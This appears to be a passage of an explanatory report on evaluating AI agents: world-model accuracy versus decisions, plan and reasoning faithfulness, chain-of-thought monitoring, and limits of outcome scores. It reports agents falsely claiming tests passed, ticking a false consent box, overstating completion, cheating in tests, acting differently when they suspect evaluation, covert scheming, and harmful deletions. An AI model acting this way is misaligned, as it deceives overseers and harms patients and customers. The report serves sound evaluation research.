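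In self-driving research, too, better prediction doesn't always mean better driving. A common test on recorded data compares a planner's proposed path with the path a human driver took. In a live test, usually in a simulator, the planner controls the car, so a small deviation can lead to situations the human driver never encountered. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues found that the two tests can rank planners in opposite orders. A simple network that predicted human paths very well drove badly, while a planner based on hand-written rules drove well but matched human paths poorly.

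This comparison measures how closely a planner imitates people, not how well a world model predicts the effects of actions, but it still shows that a test on recordings can miss errors that matter once a system acts. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise between tests on recordings and live tests. It simulates the proposed path for a few seconds and scores collisions and progress, but other road users do not react to the car. Its scores agreed better with live tests than the distance from the human path did.

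### More accurate forecasts, similar success

Language-model agents show the same gap. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, which improves its forecasts during use without retraining. The agent drafts an action, and a world model predicts the result. If the world model's confidence is high enough, the agent sees the prediction and can revise the action. WorldEvolver stores what happened and retrieves similar cases for later predictions. When a prediction is wrong, it also writes a rule to avoid repeating the mistake.

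The table gives results for Gemma 4 26B, which served as both agent and world model, in two text environments. The success rates are for an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. A task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

| | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact predictions, basic world model** | 4% | 0.4% |
| **Exact predictions, WorldEvolver** | 53% | 52% |
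| **Success, no world model** | 24% | 44% |
| **Success, WorldEvolver** | 26% | 52% |

On the household tasks, forecasts became almost 15 times as likely to be exactly right, but the agent solved only three more of the 134 tasks. With the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, success rose in two of four comparisons and fell in the other two. A rival method that retrieves past cases from a fixed library also made Gemma's forecasts more accurate, but the agent using it succeeded slightly less often than the agent with no world model.

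The researchers then erased WorldEvolver's memory between tasks. The share of exact predictions on the science tasks fell from 52 to 21 percent, while the success rate fell by about 1 percentage point, or one task out of 90. In the success test, however, the agent kept its memory across the five attempts at each task, whereas the prediction test cleared it before every attempt. The researchers explain that a wrong forecast affects success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct. In these environments, an agent that expects to find an apple in an empty fridge can look elsewhere. An agent that wrongly expects nothing to use old_exports may be unable to correct its mistake.

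### Judging what a predicted change is worth

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a method that values predictions by their effect on success. The method uses a critic, a network that estimates the agent's chance of completing the task from a given state. At each step of a household task, the agent proposed four actions, a world model predicted the result of each, and the agent took the action whose predicted result the critic rated highest.

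| How the agent chose among its proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| **Most common proposal** | 57% |
| **Critic, with predictions from an untrained world model** | 62% |
| **Critic, with predictions from a trained world model** | 66% |
| **Critic, with real results** | 70% |

The trained model's predictions were exactly right 99.7 percent of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 percent of the time when the action revealed new objects. These errors seem to have had little effect on the agent's performance. Real results also gave the agent an updated list of available actions, which the world model did not predict. Without that update, the agent scored 65 percent when choosing by real results, about the same as when choosing by predictions.

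The critic was less reliable. When two proposals differed in their real chances of success, it ranked them correctly only 57 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 71 percent for the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between its ratings. It was most accurate when the choice mattered most. Of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none, it ranked 11 correctly.

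The full method, WM-PPO, uses these comparisons as extra feedback while training the agent. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that already includes a critic. WM-PPO actually carries out some of the alternative actions and gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have recently led to better outcomes. With similar amounts of real experience, it raised success from 63.5 to 87.5 percent on household tasks and from 39 to 53 percent on science tasks, but used about three to four times as much graphics-processor time as PPO. The trained agent acts without the world model, so the benefit does not depend on using predictions to plan after training.

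One science task required the agent to select a non-living thing and put it in a box. If the agent selected air, nothing went wrong immediately, but air can't go in a box. The critics rated this step between 0.03 and 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for walking to the hallway. None of 24 continuations after selecting air succeeded, while 19 of 24 succeeded after going to the hallway. A score for predicting the next message would weight these two steps equally.

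The world model also had to keep learning, because the agent reached new situations as it improved, and a world model fixed at the start of training became less accurate there. Late in training on the science tasks, in the cases with the largest gaps, comparisons based on the fixed model favoured the better action 53 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 93 percent for an updated model. A company that tests a world model once and then retrains its agent can't assume that the test result still holds.

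### When agents have an exact simulator

If inaccurate prediction were the main obstacle, agents with a perfect simulator should do much better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that accept images. At each step, an agent could act in the environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban.

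The models also answered questions about images, such as how a scene would look from another position. No exact simulator exists for a photograph, so the researchers offered them a video generator instead. The table gives averages across tasks, and "used" means a model called the tool at least once in a task.

| Model | Used exact simulator | Success without it | Success with it available | Used video generator |
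|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 27% | 27% | 22% | 9.7% |
| **GPT-4o** | 18% | 40% | 36% | 0.2% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 61% | 41% | 43% | 0.9% |
| **GPT-5** | 21% | 47% | 48% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 36.8% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 66% | 42% | 38% | 36.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL 7B** | 7% | 20% | 20% | 0.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL 32B** | 53% | 40% | 34% | 0.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL 72B** | 22% | 37% | 33% | 1.2% |

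The study's best-known figure, that some agents use simulation less than 1 percent of the time, comes from tests with the video generator. With the exact simulator, the lowest rate was about 7 percent. Access to the simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models, by up to 8 points, and raised it by 1 or 2 points for the two GPT-5 models. The largest gain was on the frozen lake, where GPT-5 improved from 77 to 89 percent. A wrong step there ends the attempt, so checking each step first is especially valuable.

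Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15 percent of predicted rollouts. Some repeated the same simulation without making progress, or misread the result. Others simulated only the action they already favoured and became more confident in a wrong belief. The researchers used GPT-4o to help classify the causes, so the breakdown is approximate. Agents that called the simulator more often tended to fail more, but this may be because they called it more on harder tasks.

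Forcing agents to simulate before acting reduced average success on all four tasks. The procedure may explain part of the drop because, as the researchers describe it, each simulation uses one of a limited number of steps, leaving fewer for the task.

Changing the instructions to encourage simulation made little difference. Training the smallest Qwen model on 531 successful examples made it use simulation more and raised its success on the frozen lake from 45 to 48 percent, but this did not carry over to an unfamiliar type of question. Chu and colleagues caution that agents need to know when to use a simulator and how to interpret its results, not just have access to one.

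All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked its own simulators on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that current models can be much better at using simulation. But those tasks were different, and the result does not show how often such a model would consult a simulator provided by someone else.

### Measuring errors that change the decision

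Chu and colleagues propose that evaluators judge world models by the decisions they support. Reka's *WorldModelGym* does this directly. Reka develops AI models, and this is the company's own benchmark. Each question gives a world model a starting situation and five sequences of actions, one of them random. The model predicts the total reward of each sequence, and the benchmark selects the one with the highest prediction. The score is

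$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each R is the real reward. In one example, a robot arm has to press a button. The best sequence earns 620, three similar ones earn 272, 265 and 211, and the random one earns 33. A model that selects the 272 sequence has a regret of 348/587, or 0.59. A model that predicts 300 for the best sequence and 100 for all the others is badly wrong about the rewards, but its regret is zero.

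A model can also reach zero regret by luck, so Reka separately reports how far the predicted rewards are from the real ones. Because the benchmark supplies the sequences and runs each one without changes, it doesn't test whether an agent would propose a good plan or notice when a plan is failing.

The company could score its agent by regret if the agent predicts the result of each plan and the company then tests every plan on a copy of the server, with the clock moved past the end of the month. Suppose the agent predicts the free space to within a gigabyte every time but chooses to delete old_exports, and billing fails. Its regret is large even though its average error is tiny. The company should look for the prediction that would have changed the agent's choice had it been correct, in this case the one about billing.

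The company would learn more from a few servers where one option does serious damage than from a hundred where every option is safe, because any choice among safe options has zero regret. It should report the worst cases as well as the average, since the agent may do well on 99 servers and destroy the only copy of the invoices on the hundredth. An engineer should also add their own options to the comparison, because otherwise an agent that proposes only harmful plans and picks the least harmful would receive a perfect score.

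## Whether agents act on the plans and reasons they state

An agent's stated plans and predictions help the company predict its behaviour only if the agent acts on them. Suppose the agent writes, "No program has opened old_exports in the last 40 days, so I can delete it," and then deletes the folder. The company can use this sentence to predict what the agent will do on other servers only if the agent would have kept the folder if it had found a recent access in the logs. Faithfulness is researchers' term for the degree to which an agent's stated reasoning and plans determine what it does.

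Faithfulness can fail at three points. The agent may write reasons that differ from what it represents internally. It may reach a conclusion that does not follow from the reasons it wrote, or it may state one decision and carry out another. The last failure is the easiest to test for, because the stated decision and the action are both recorded.

### From conclusion to action

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested language-model agents in simulated Texas Hold'em poker, with 200 hands for each of three models. Some of the agents had to reason step by step, state their decision on a labelled line, and end the reply with a machine-readable action, which the simulator carried out. The action contradicted the labelled decision 0.7 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

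Wang also tried a cruder method. A program searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the agent's decision. By this measure, Haiku contradicted itself 26 percent of the time and Flash-Lite 22 percent. Most of these contradictions were mistakes by the program. An agent that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often picked the wrong one. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the program had almost nothing to search.

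The low rates come from an easy test, because the decision and the action appear close together in the same reply. An agent working on a server may announce a decision and act on it 20 commands later, after seeing new information. Even so, a company that wants to compare an agent's decisions with its actions should ask the agent to state each decision in a fixed format.

### From reasoning to conclusion

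In a second test, the agents had to show how they reached each decision. They wrote down their equity (the estimated chance of winning) and the pot odds (the cost of staying in the hand divided by the size of the pot after paying it). If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The agents then restated a rule from their instructions: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

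In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, so the rule required a raise at any equity above 0.217. Haiku restated the rule correctly but then called, explaining that its hand was only marginal against several opponents.

Haiku misapplied the rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11 percent, so this link was much weaker than the one from decision to action. Wang compared each decision with a reference action calculated from simulated hands. Of the 653 Haiku errors Wang could classify, 38 percent came from bad equity estimates and 33 percent from misapplying the rule, while the other 29 percent were close calls. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplying the rule accounted for only 8 percent of errors.

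In 99.5 percent of the cases where Haiku misapplied the rule, it played more cautiously than the rule required. If it had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions. Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out caveats about the quality of the hand. Haiku misapplied the rule in 6.8 percent of decisions under these instructions, compared with 13.9 percent under the original ones.

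The rule is a simplification, so some of this caution may have been good play. But anyone who used it to predict Haiku's play would have expected many raises that Haiku didn't make. The remark about marginal strength fits the call better, but Haiku wrote it after stating its decision, so it may be a justification rather than the actual reason.

The company could automatically check whether the agent's decision follows from its stated reasons. If the company's rule allows deleting a folder only after 40 days without access, a short script can catch an agent that writes that a program opened the folder 25 days ago but decides to delete it anyway. The script would miss a false input, such as a claim of 60 days without access when the logs cover only a week.

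### From belief to written reasoning

A model can give a valid argument that isn't the reason for its decision. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could bias a model's answer without appearing in its explanation, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with models that reason at length before answering. They add a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint about 25 percent and 39 percent of the time, respectively.

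The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which models sometimes answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?". At least one of the two written arguments must be wrong, however plausible it sounds.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need to write at length to work out the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or it may hide its real reasoning within the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness, so a correct answer does not rule out unfaithful reasoning.

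A better test is to change the fact that the agent called decisive and see whether it then acts differently. *Position* (2026) describes this method for language models in general. On a copy of the server, the company could add a log entry showing that a program opened old_exports yesterday. If the agent still deletes the folder, the lack of recent access was not its deciding reason. If it keeps the folder, the log entry affected its decision, though other unstated reasons may have too.

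Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, reach a similar conclusion from models' internal activity. They looked for concepts that were active both when a model wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly, then suppressed those concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A close match between the two sets of concepts was not enough to show that the shared ones drove the answer.

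*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research indicating that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A model may depend on its intermediate results in a long calculation, but it may not need any written work to decide to delete a folder. An agent's reasons for a simple but destructive command could therefore be less informative than its working on a hard mathematics problem.

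### Knowing a fact without acting on it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how well an agent's actions fit its own picture of the world. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers used probes to estimate its belief q, a probability for each possible state, and inferred from its choices how much value g it placed on each state. The belief-action gap for an action a is

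$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s_{a'})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s_a)\right]$$

where s_a is the state that follows from taking action a in state s. The gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action according to its own belief.

Suppose the agent on the server is 80 percent sure that nothing uses old_exports. Deleting the folder is worth 10 points if nothing uses it and −100 if something does, while compressing the log files is worth 5 either way. Deleting is worth −12 points on average, which is 17 less than compressing, so an agent that deletes the folder has a gap of 17. An agent that is 99 percent sure expects 8.9 points from deleting, so its gap is zero if it deletes the folder, even if the billing program needs it. The measure therefore distinguishes an agent that acts against its own belief from one that acts on a false belief.

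Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the agent had to choose immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Reasoning did not make the agent's internal representation of the grid clearer, since the probes identified the agent's exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterwards.

The fall in the gap is hard to interpret because the researchers inferred the agent's values from the same kind of choices they then judged. The inferred values predicted 29 percent of new choices made without reasoning and 45 percent of those made with it. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25 percent. Values that fit the choices better tend to produce a smaller gap, so part of the fall may be due to how the gap was measured.

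In three cases, the agent moved into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases from known failures and asked the question separately, so the agent may have worked out the answer only when asked.

The researchers also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In a typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the text. But when the researchers gave the agent reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 60 to 67 percent on the move that matched that reasoning and 13 to 17 percent on its original move. Written reasoning can therefore influence an action even if it doesn't fully explain what caused it. The study covers one fairly small model and one grid layout, so the figures may not apply to an agent managing a server.

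### How often agents follow their own plans

A plan covers several actions, so an agent has more chances to depart from what it said. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then work on the task, alternating between reasoning and acting. The agents could still see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program then checked whether they had carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions between steps.

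The table gives the share of plans that survived intact on the ALFWorld household tasks.

| Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4** | 27% | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| **Qwen3.6 35B** | 24% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 22% | 50% | 5% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4 wrote few plans longer than seven steps, so its result of zero is weak evidence. Across plans of all lengths, the range was 28 to 45 percent on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, and 12 to 25 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs.

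One missed step is enough to fail the test, so longer plans fail more often even when the agent is equally reliable at each step. An agent that carries out each step 80 percent of the time would complete a four-step plan 41 percent of the time and a seven-step plan 21 percent of the time. This could explain DeepSeek-V4's decline between the two middle columns, but the other two models declined more steeply. The figures are also rough. Two people who judged the same 100 runs agreed on only 71 of them, and the program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

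### When departing from a plan is sensible

Suppose an agent plans to look for an apple in the fridge and then in the cupboard, and finds it in the fridge. It should skip the cupboard, although a strict comparison with the plan would count skipping it as a failure.

Oota and colleagues also built agents that had to follow their plans. One version followed the original plan unchanged, and another revised the remaining steps as it went. Revising worked better on household tasks for all three models, with success rates of 63, 66 and 55 percent, compared with 56, 55 and 52 percent for the unchanged plan. This may be because agents in those tasks discover where things are as they search. On bug fixing, two of the three models did better with the unchanged plan.

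One of the study's largest gains, from 48 to 92 percent for DeepSeek-V4 on household tasks, came from a version that usually tried three or four plans, each from a fresh start, and kept the best result. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts, which may not be possible on a live server.

Coding agents often depart from their stated plans in real work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed records of developers using these agents. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a log of actions, agents abandoned 28 percent of planned steps on average. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35).

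This suggests that many departures are harmless, but the comparison was coarse because it sorted actions into only six types, such as reading files and running commands. Deleting the right folder and deleting the wrong one could be counted as the same type of action. The comparison would also miss damage that nobody traced to the agent.

The agents' final reports were a poor way to tell whether the agents had followed their plans. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done (correlation 0.55). One agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them.

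Agents can also have good reason to override a developer's plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of coding agents working on software bugs. In most runs, the agents were told to follow a set plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the code and check the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

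Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, but they fixed some bugs only without it. In several of these cases, the planned reproduction test was wrong, and the agent kept changing the code but never passed it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have seen the solution during training.

Whether a departure from the plan is acceptable therefore depends on what the skipped step was for and what the agent learned before skipping it. If the agent on the server planned to find out which programs use old_exports, it could reasonably skip that step after finding an engineer's up-to-date list of them. If it skips the step without learning anything, people at the company who rely on the plan will wrongly believe that the check took place.

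The company could require the agent to record each change of plan, with the observation that prompted it, before continuing. That record might also be unfaithful, so the company could test it by removing the engineer's list from a copy of the server and seeing whether the agent goes back to its original plan.

### Losing the plan during a long task

An agent may also depart from a plan because the plan has lost its influence. Mehta and Datta (2026) studied this in *Plans Fade Fast*, using Llama 3.1 70B on 80 household tasks. They replayed each task to the model twice with the same actions and observations, once with the exchange in which the agent had stated its plan and once without it. They then compared the model's internal activity just before each action across the two replays, using a measure that is zero when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction.

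The average difference fell 4.1-fold, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. This drop does not show that the model forgot the plan. The agent wrote its first response with the plan in view, and by the second action both versions of the history included that response, so the version without the plan still contained some of the plan's content. The two versions also differed in length. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the measured difference grew over time.

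In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta shortened the agent's history, as developers often do when a task produces more text than a model can read at once. The agent succeeded in 57 percent of runs with its full history and in 22 percent when it kept only its basic instructions and the four latest messages. When it also kept its plan, it succeeded in 21 percent. The researchers no longer had the results for individual tasks and could not calculate margins of error, but the large drop suggests that the agent needed more of its earlier history than just the plan.

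Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents of the plan every five steps improved their success at fixing bugs. A reminder may help an agent that still has its observations, but it can't replace observations the agent has lost. On the server, an agent could faithfully follow the step "delete the unused folder" after losing the log output that showed the billing program opening that folder.

### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

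Imperfect reasoning can still help reveal a problem. To measure how much, an evaluator can compare a monitor that sees only an agent's actions with one that also sees its reasoning. Suppose that, at the same rate of false alarms, the first catches 60 of 100 harmful runs and the second catches 80. Access to the reasoning then adds 20 percentage points to the detection rate. An evaluator who tested only the second monitor might credit the reasoning with all 80 detections.

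*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies small models that pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that saw their reasoning. In some examples, the reasoning explicitly linked the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer did not mention the link. The "action" in these examples was a short written answer, which gives a monitor little evidence. Seeing the reasoning could help less with an agent on a server, whose commands leave a detailed record.

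Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of this kind for their own models. OpenAI's monitoring evaluations build on Guan and colleagues' paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The companies use different tasks and measures, so their results do not show whose models are easiest to monitor. A shrinking gain could mean either that the reasoning has become less informative or that monitors have become better at judging actions.

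The result also depends on the monitor. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), two language models that read an agent's reasoning were poor at spotting harmful replies, while a probe applied to the same passages did well.

Recent models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained readable and informative. A company that moves its agent to a newer model should repeat the comparison before relying on written reasoning as a warning. It should also keep monitoring the agent's commands, because an agent can delete a folder without writing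 down its reasons.

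## What final outcomes establish and what they miss

An agent's stated plans and reasons can mislead, so the company might ignore them and judge the agent only by how its tasks end. Most agent benchmarks do this, for good reasons.

### Why evaluators score outcomes

The company wants 40 gigabytes of free space and no broken programs. A grader can measure both by checking the disk and the programs. Plans and predictions matter to the company only if they affect these results. Coding agents often drop planned steps with no visible effect on whether developers keep the code, so a score for following plans would penalize a lot of harmless behaviour.

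People also rarely dispute an outcome. In Oota and colleagues' study, two people judged whether agents had followed their plans, and they often disagreed. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether the month's invoices went out.

An outcome score doesn't depend on correctly interpreting why the agent acted as it did. A failed billing run counts against the agent whether it misread the folder, mispredicted the effect of deleting it, or predicted the effect correctly and deleted it anyway. Checks on the agent's conduct can miss failures that an outcome score would catch. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's record against them. At one threshold, its check on the agent's replies flagged only 48 percent of the customer-service runs that had failed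 by outcome.

Evaluators need to check the result itself because the agent's own report can be wrong. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models on arranging care for simulated patients. In 717 runs, the agent clearly claimed in its final summary that the case was complete, but in 233 of those runs (32 percent) it had not achieved everything the case required.

### What 300 successful runs show

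Suppose the company tests the agent 300 times and nothing goes wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, so establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The true rate may be far below the bound, but if it is 1 percent, an agent that works on 1,000 servers will damage about 10 of them.

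Test runs are often not independent, because agents repeat their mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues ran each model three times on every case. When a model acted without a required permission in at least one run of a case, it did so in two or more runs 68 percent of the time. If the company's 300 tests were ten runs on each of 30 servers, and the agent always did the same thing on the same server, the tests would count as only 30 independent runs, and the upper bound would be 9.5 percent.

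The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If every test server has a backup, an agent that succeeds only because of the backups will pass all 300 tests, and another 3,000 runs on such servers would tighten the bound without revealing the problem. More runs also can't reveal a problem that appears only after the test ends, such as when the billing program next runs.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't put a model in every environment, so they have to rely on more limited tests. They can still choose those tests well. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and it recommends that tests match the range and length of the tasks a model will face.

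### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of behavioural tests of models.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. The researchers compared a test with roughly similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

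All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The researchers think that what a model believed the test was measuring mattered more than whether it suspected a test. Attempts succeeded 61 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it then treated the warnings as a trick. The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better on it tended to do better in real use.

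Other tests may make models look safer than they are. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such actions before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. However, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed awareness of the test from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

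An evaluator needs to know the direction and size of this effect to correct for it. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for reporting neither for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model did in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic's 2026 risk report also considers the possibility that models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

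The company could recalculate its bound using only the runs in which the agent showed no sign of suspecting a test. If the agent mentions a test in 240 of 300 runs, the remaining 60, if none contains a failure, give an upper bound of about 5 percent on the failure rate. This bound may still be too low, because a model can suspect a test without saying so, as Claude apparently did in some tests of destructive actions.

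More realistic tests would help, but they wouldn't remove every difficulty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no cases of research sabotage in tests of three Anthropic models, but cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding.

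### Correct outcomes from rule-breaking

A correct outcome can also come from an action that the agent should never have taken. AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the test. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may appear to have an ability it hasn't demonstrated if it completes a hard task by exploiting the test.

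Rule-breaking is also common in routine office work. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. GPT-5 read the transcripts and checked whether each agent followed company policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The table compares the ordinary success rate with the rate after the researchers excluded runs that failed any check.

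| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violations | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of customer. Mistral Large 3 did better than Kimi K2 Thinking on retail tasks when only outcomes counted, but worse when violations counted too. Mistral's violations included inventing flight details and getting refunds wrong. Such mistakes can harm a customer even when the company's database ends up correct.

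Vasudevan and colleagues built the 47 simulated cases in BABA-Bench from real ones that expert advocates had reviewed. In one real case, a patient needed a walker, and the advocate had to find out which insurance plan would pay, get a prescription and order the walker. The benchmark's rules protect patients by requiring an agent to have the patient's permission before it shares records and to confirm each fact with a suitable source before using it.

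Agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 (28 percent) they broke at least one rule that the benchmark checks. That share rose from 11 percent on the easiest cases to 24 percent on the middle group and 45 percent on the hardest. A company that tests an agent only on easy tasks may underestimate how often it will break rules on hard ones.

In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for permission to contact the patient's primary care office, and the patient agreed. It then ticked a box on a form stating that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, although it had never raised the subject. Later it gave a wheelchair clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number and said the patient had authorized this. Sixteen runs by various models reached the required outcomes in this case, and all of them included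 the false statement on the form.

Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes most often, in 82 percent of its runs, but broke a rule in 36 percent of those successful runs. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved them in 54 percent of its runs and broke a rule in 14 percent of those. The violations don't look like shortcuts. When the same model handled the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation took six more steps on average.

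Outcome scores can also hide a change in how an agent works. When the researchers reduced how much Muse Spark 1.2 reasoned, the share of runs with correct outcomes fell from 52.5 to 44 percent, while the share that both reached the correct outcome and followed the rules fell from 44 to 17 percent. Among runs with correct outcomes, the share that broke a rule rose from 16 to 61 percent. A company that reduced its agent's reasoning to save money and checked only outcomes would see the modest decline in correct outcomes but miss the larger increase in rule violations.

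### How far to trust the violation counts

Language models that judge transcripts make mistakes. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged despite a correct outcome, and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model. Some false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". The review covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have biased the results in its favour.

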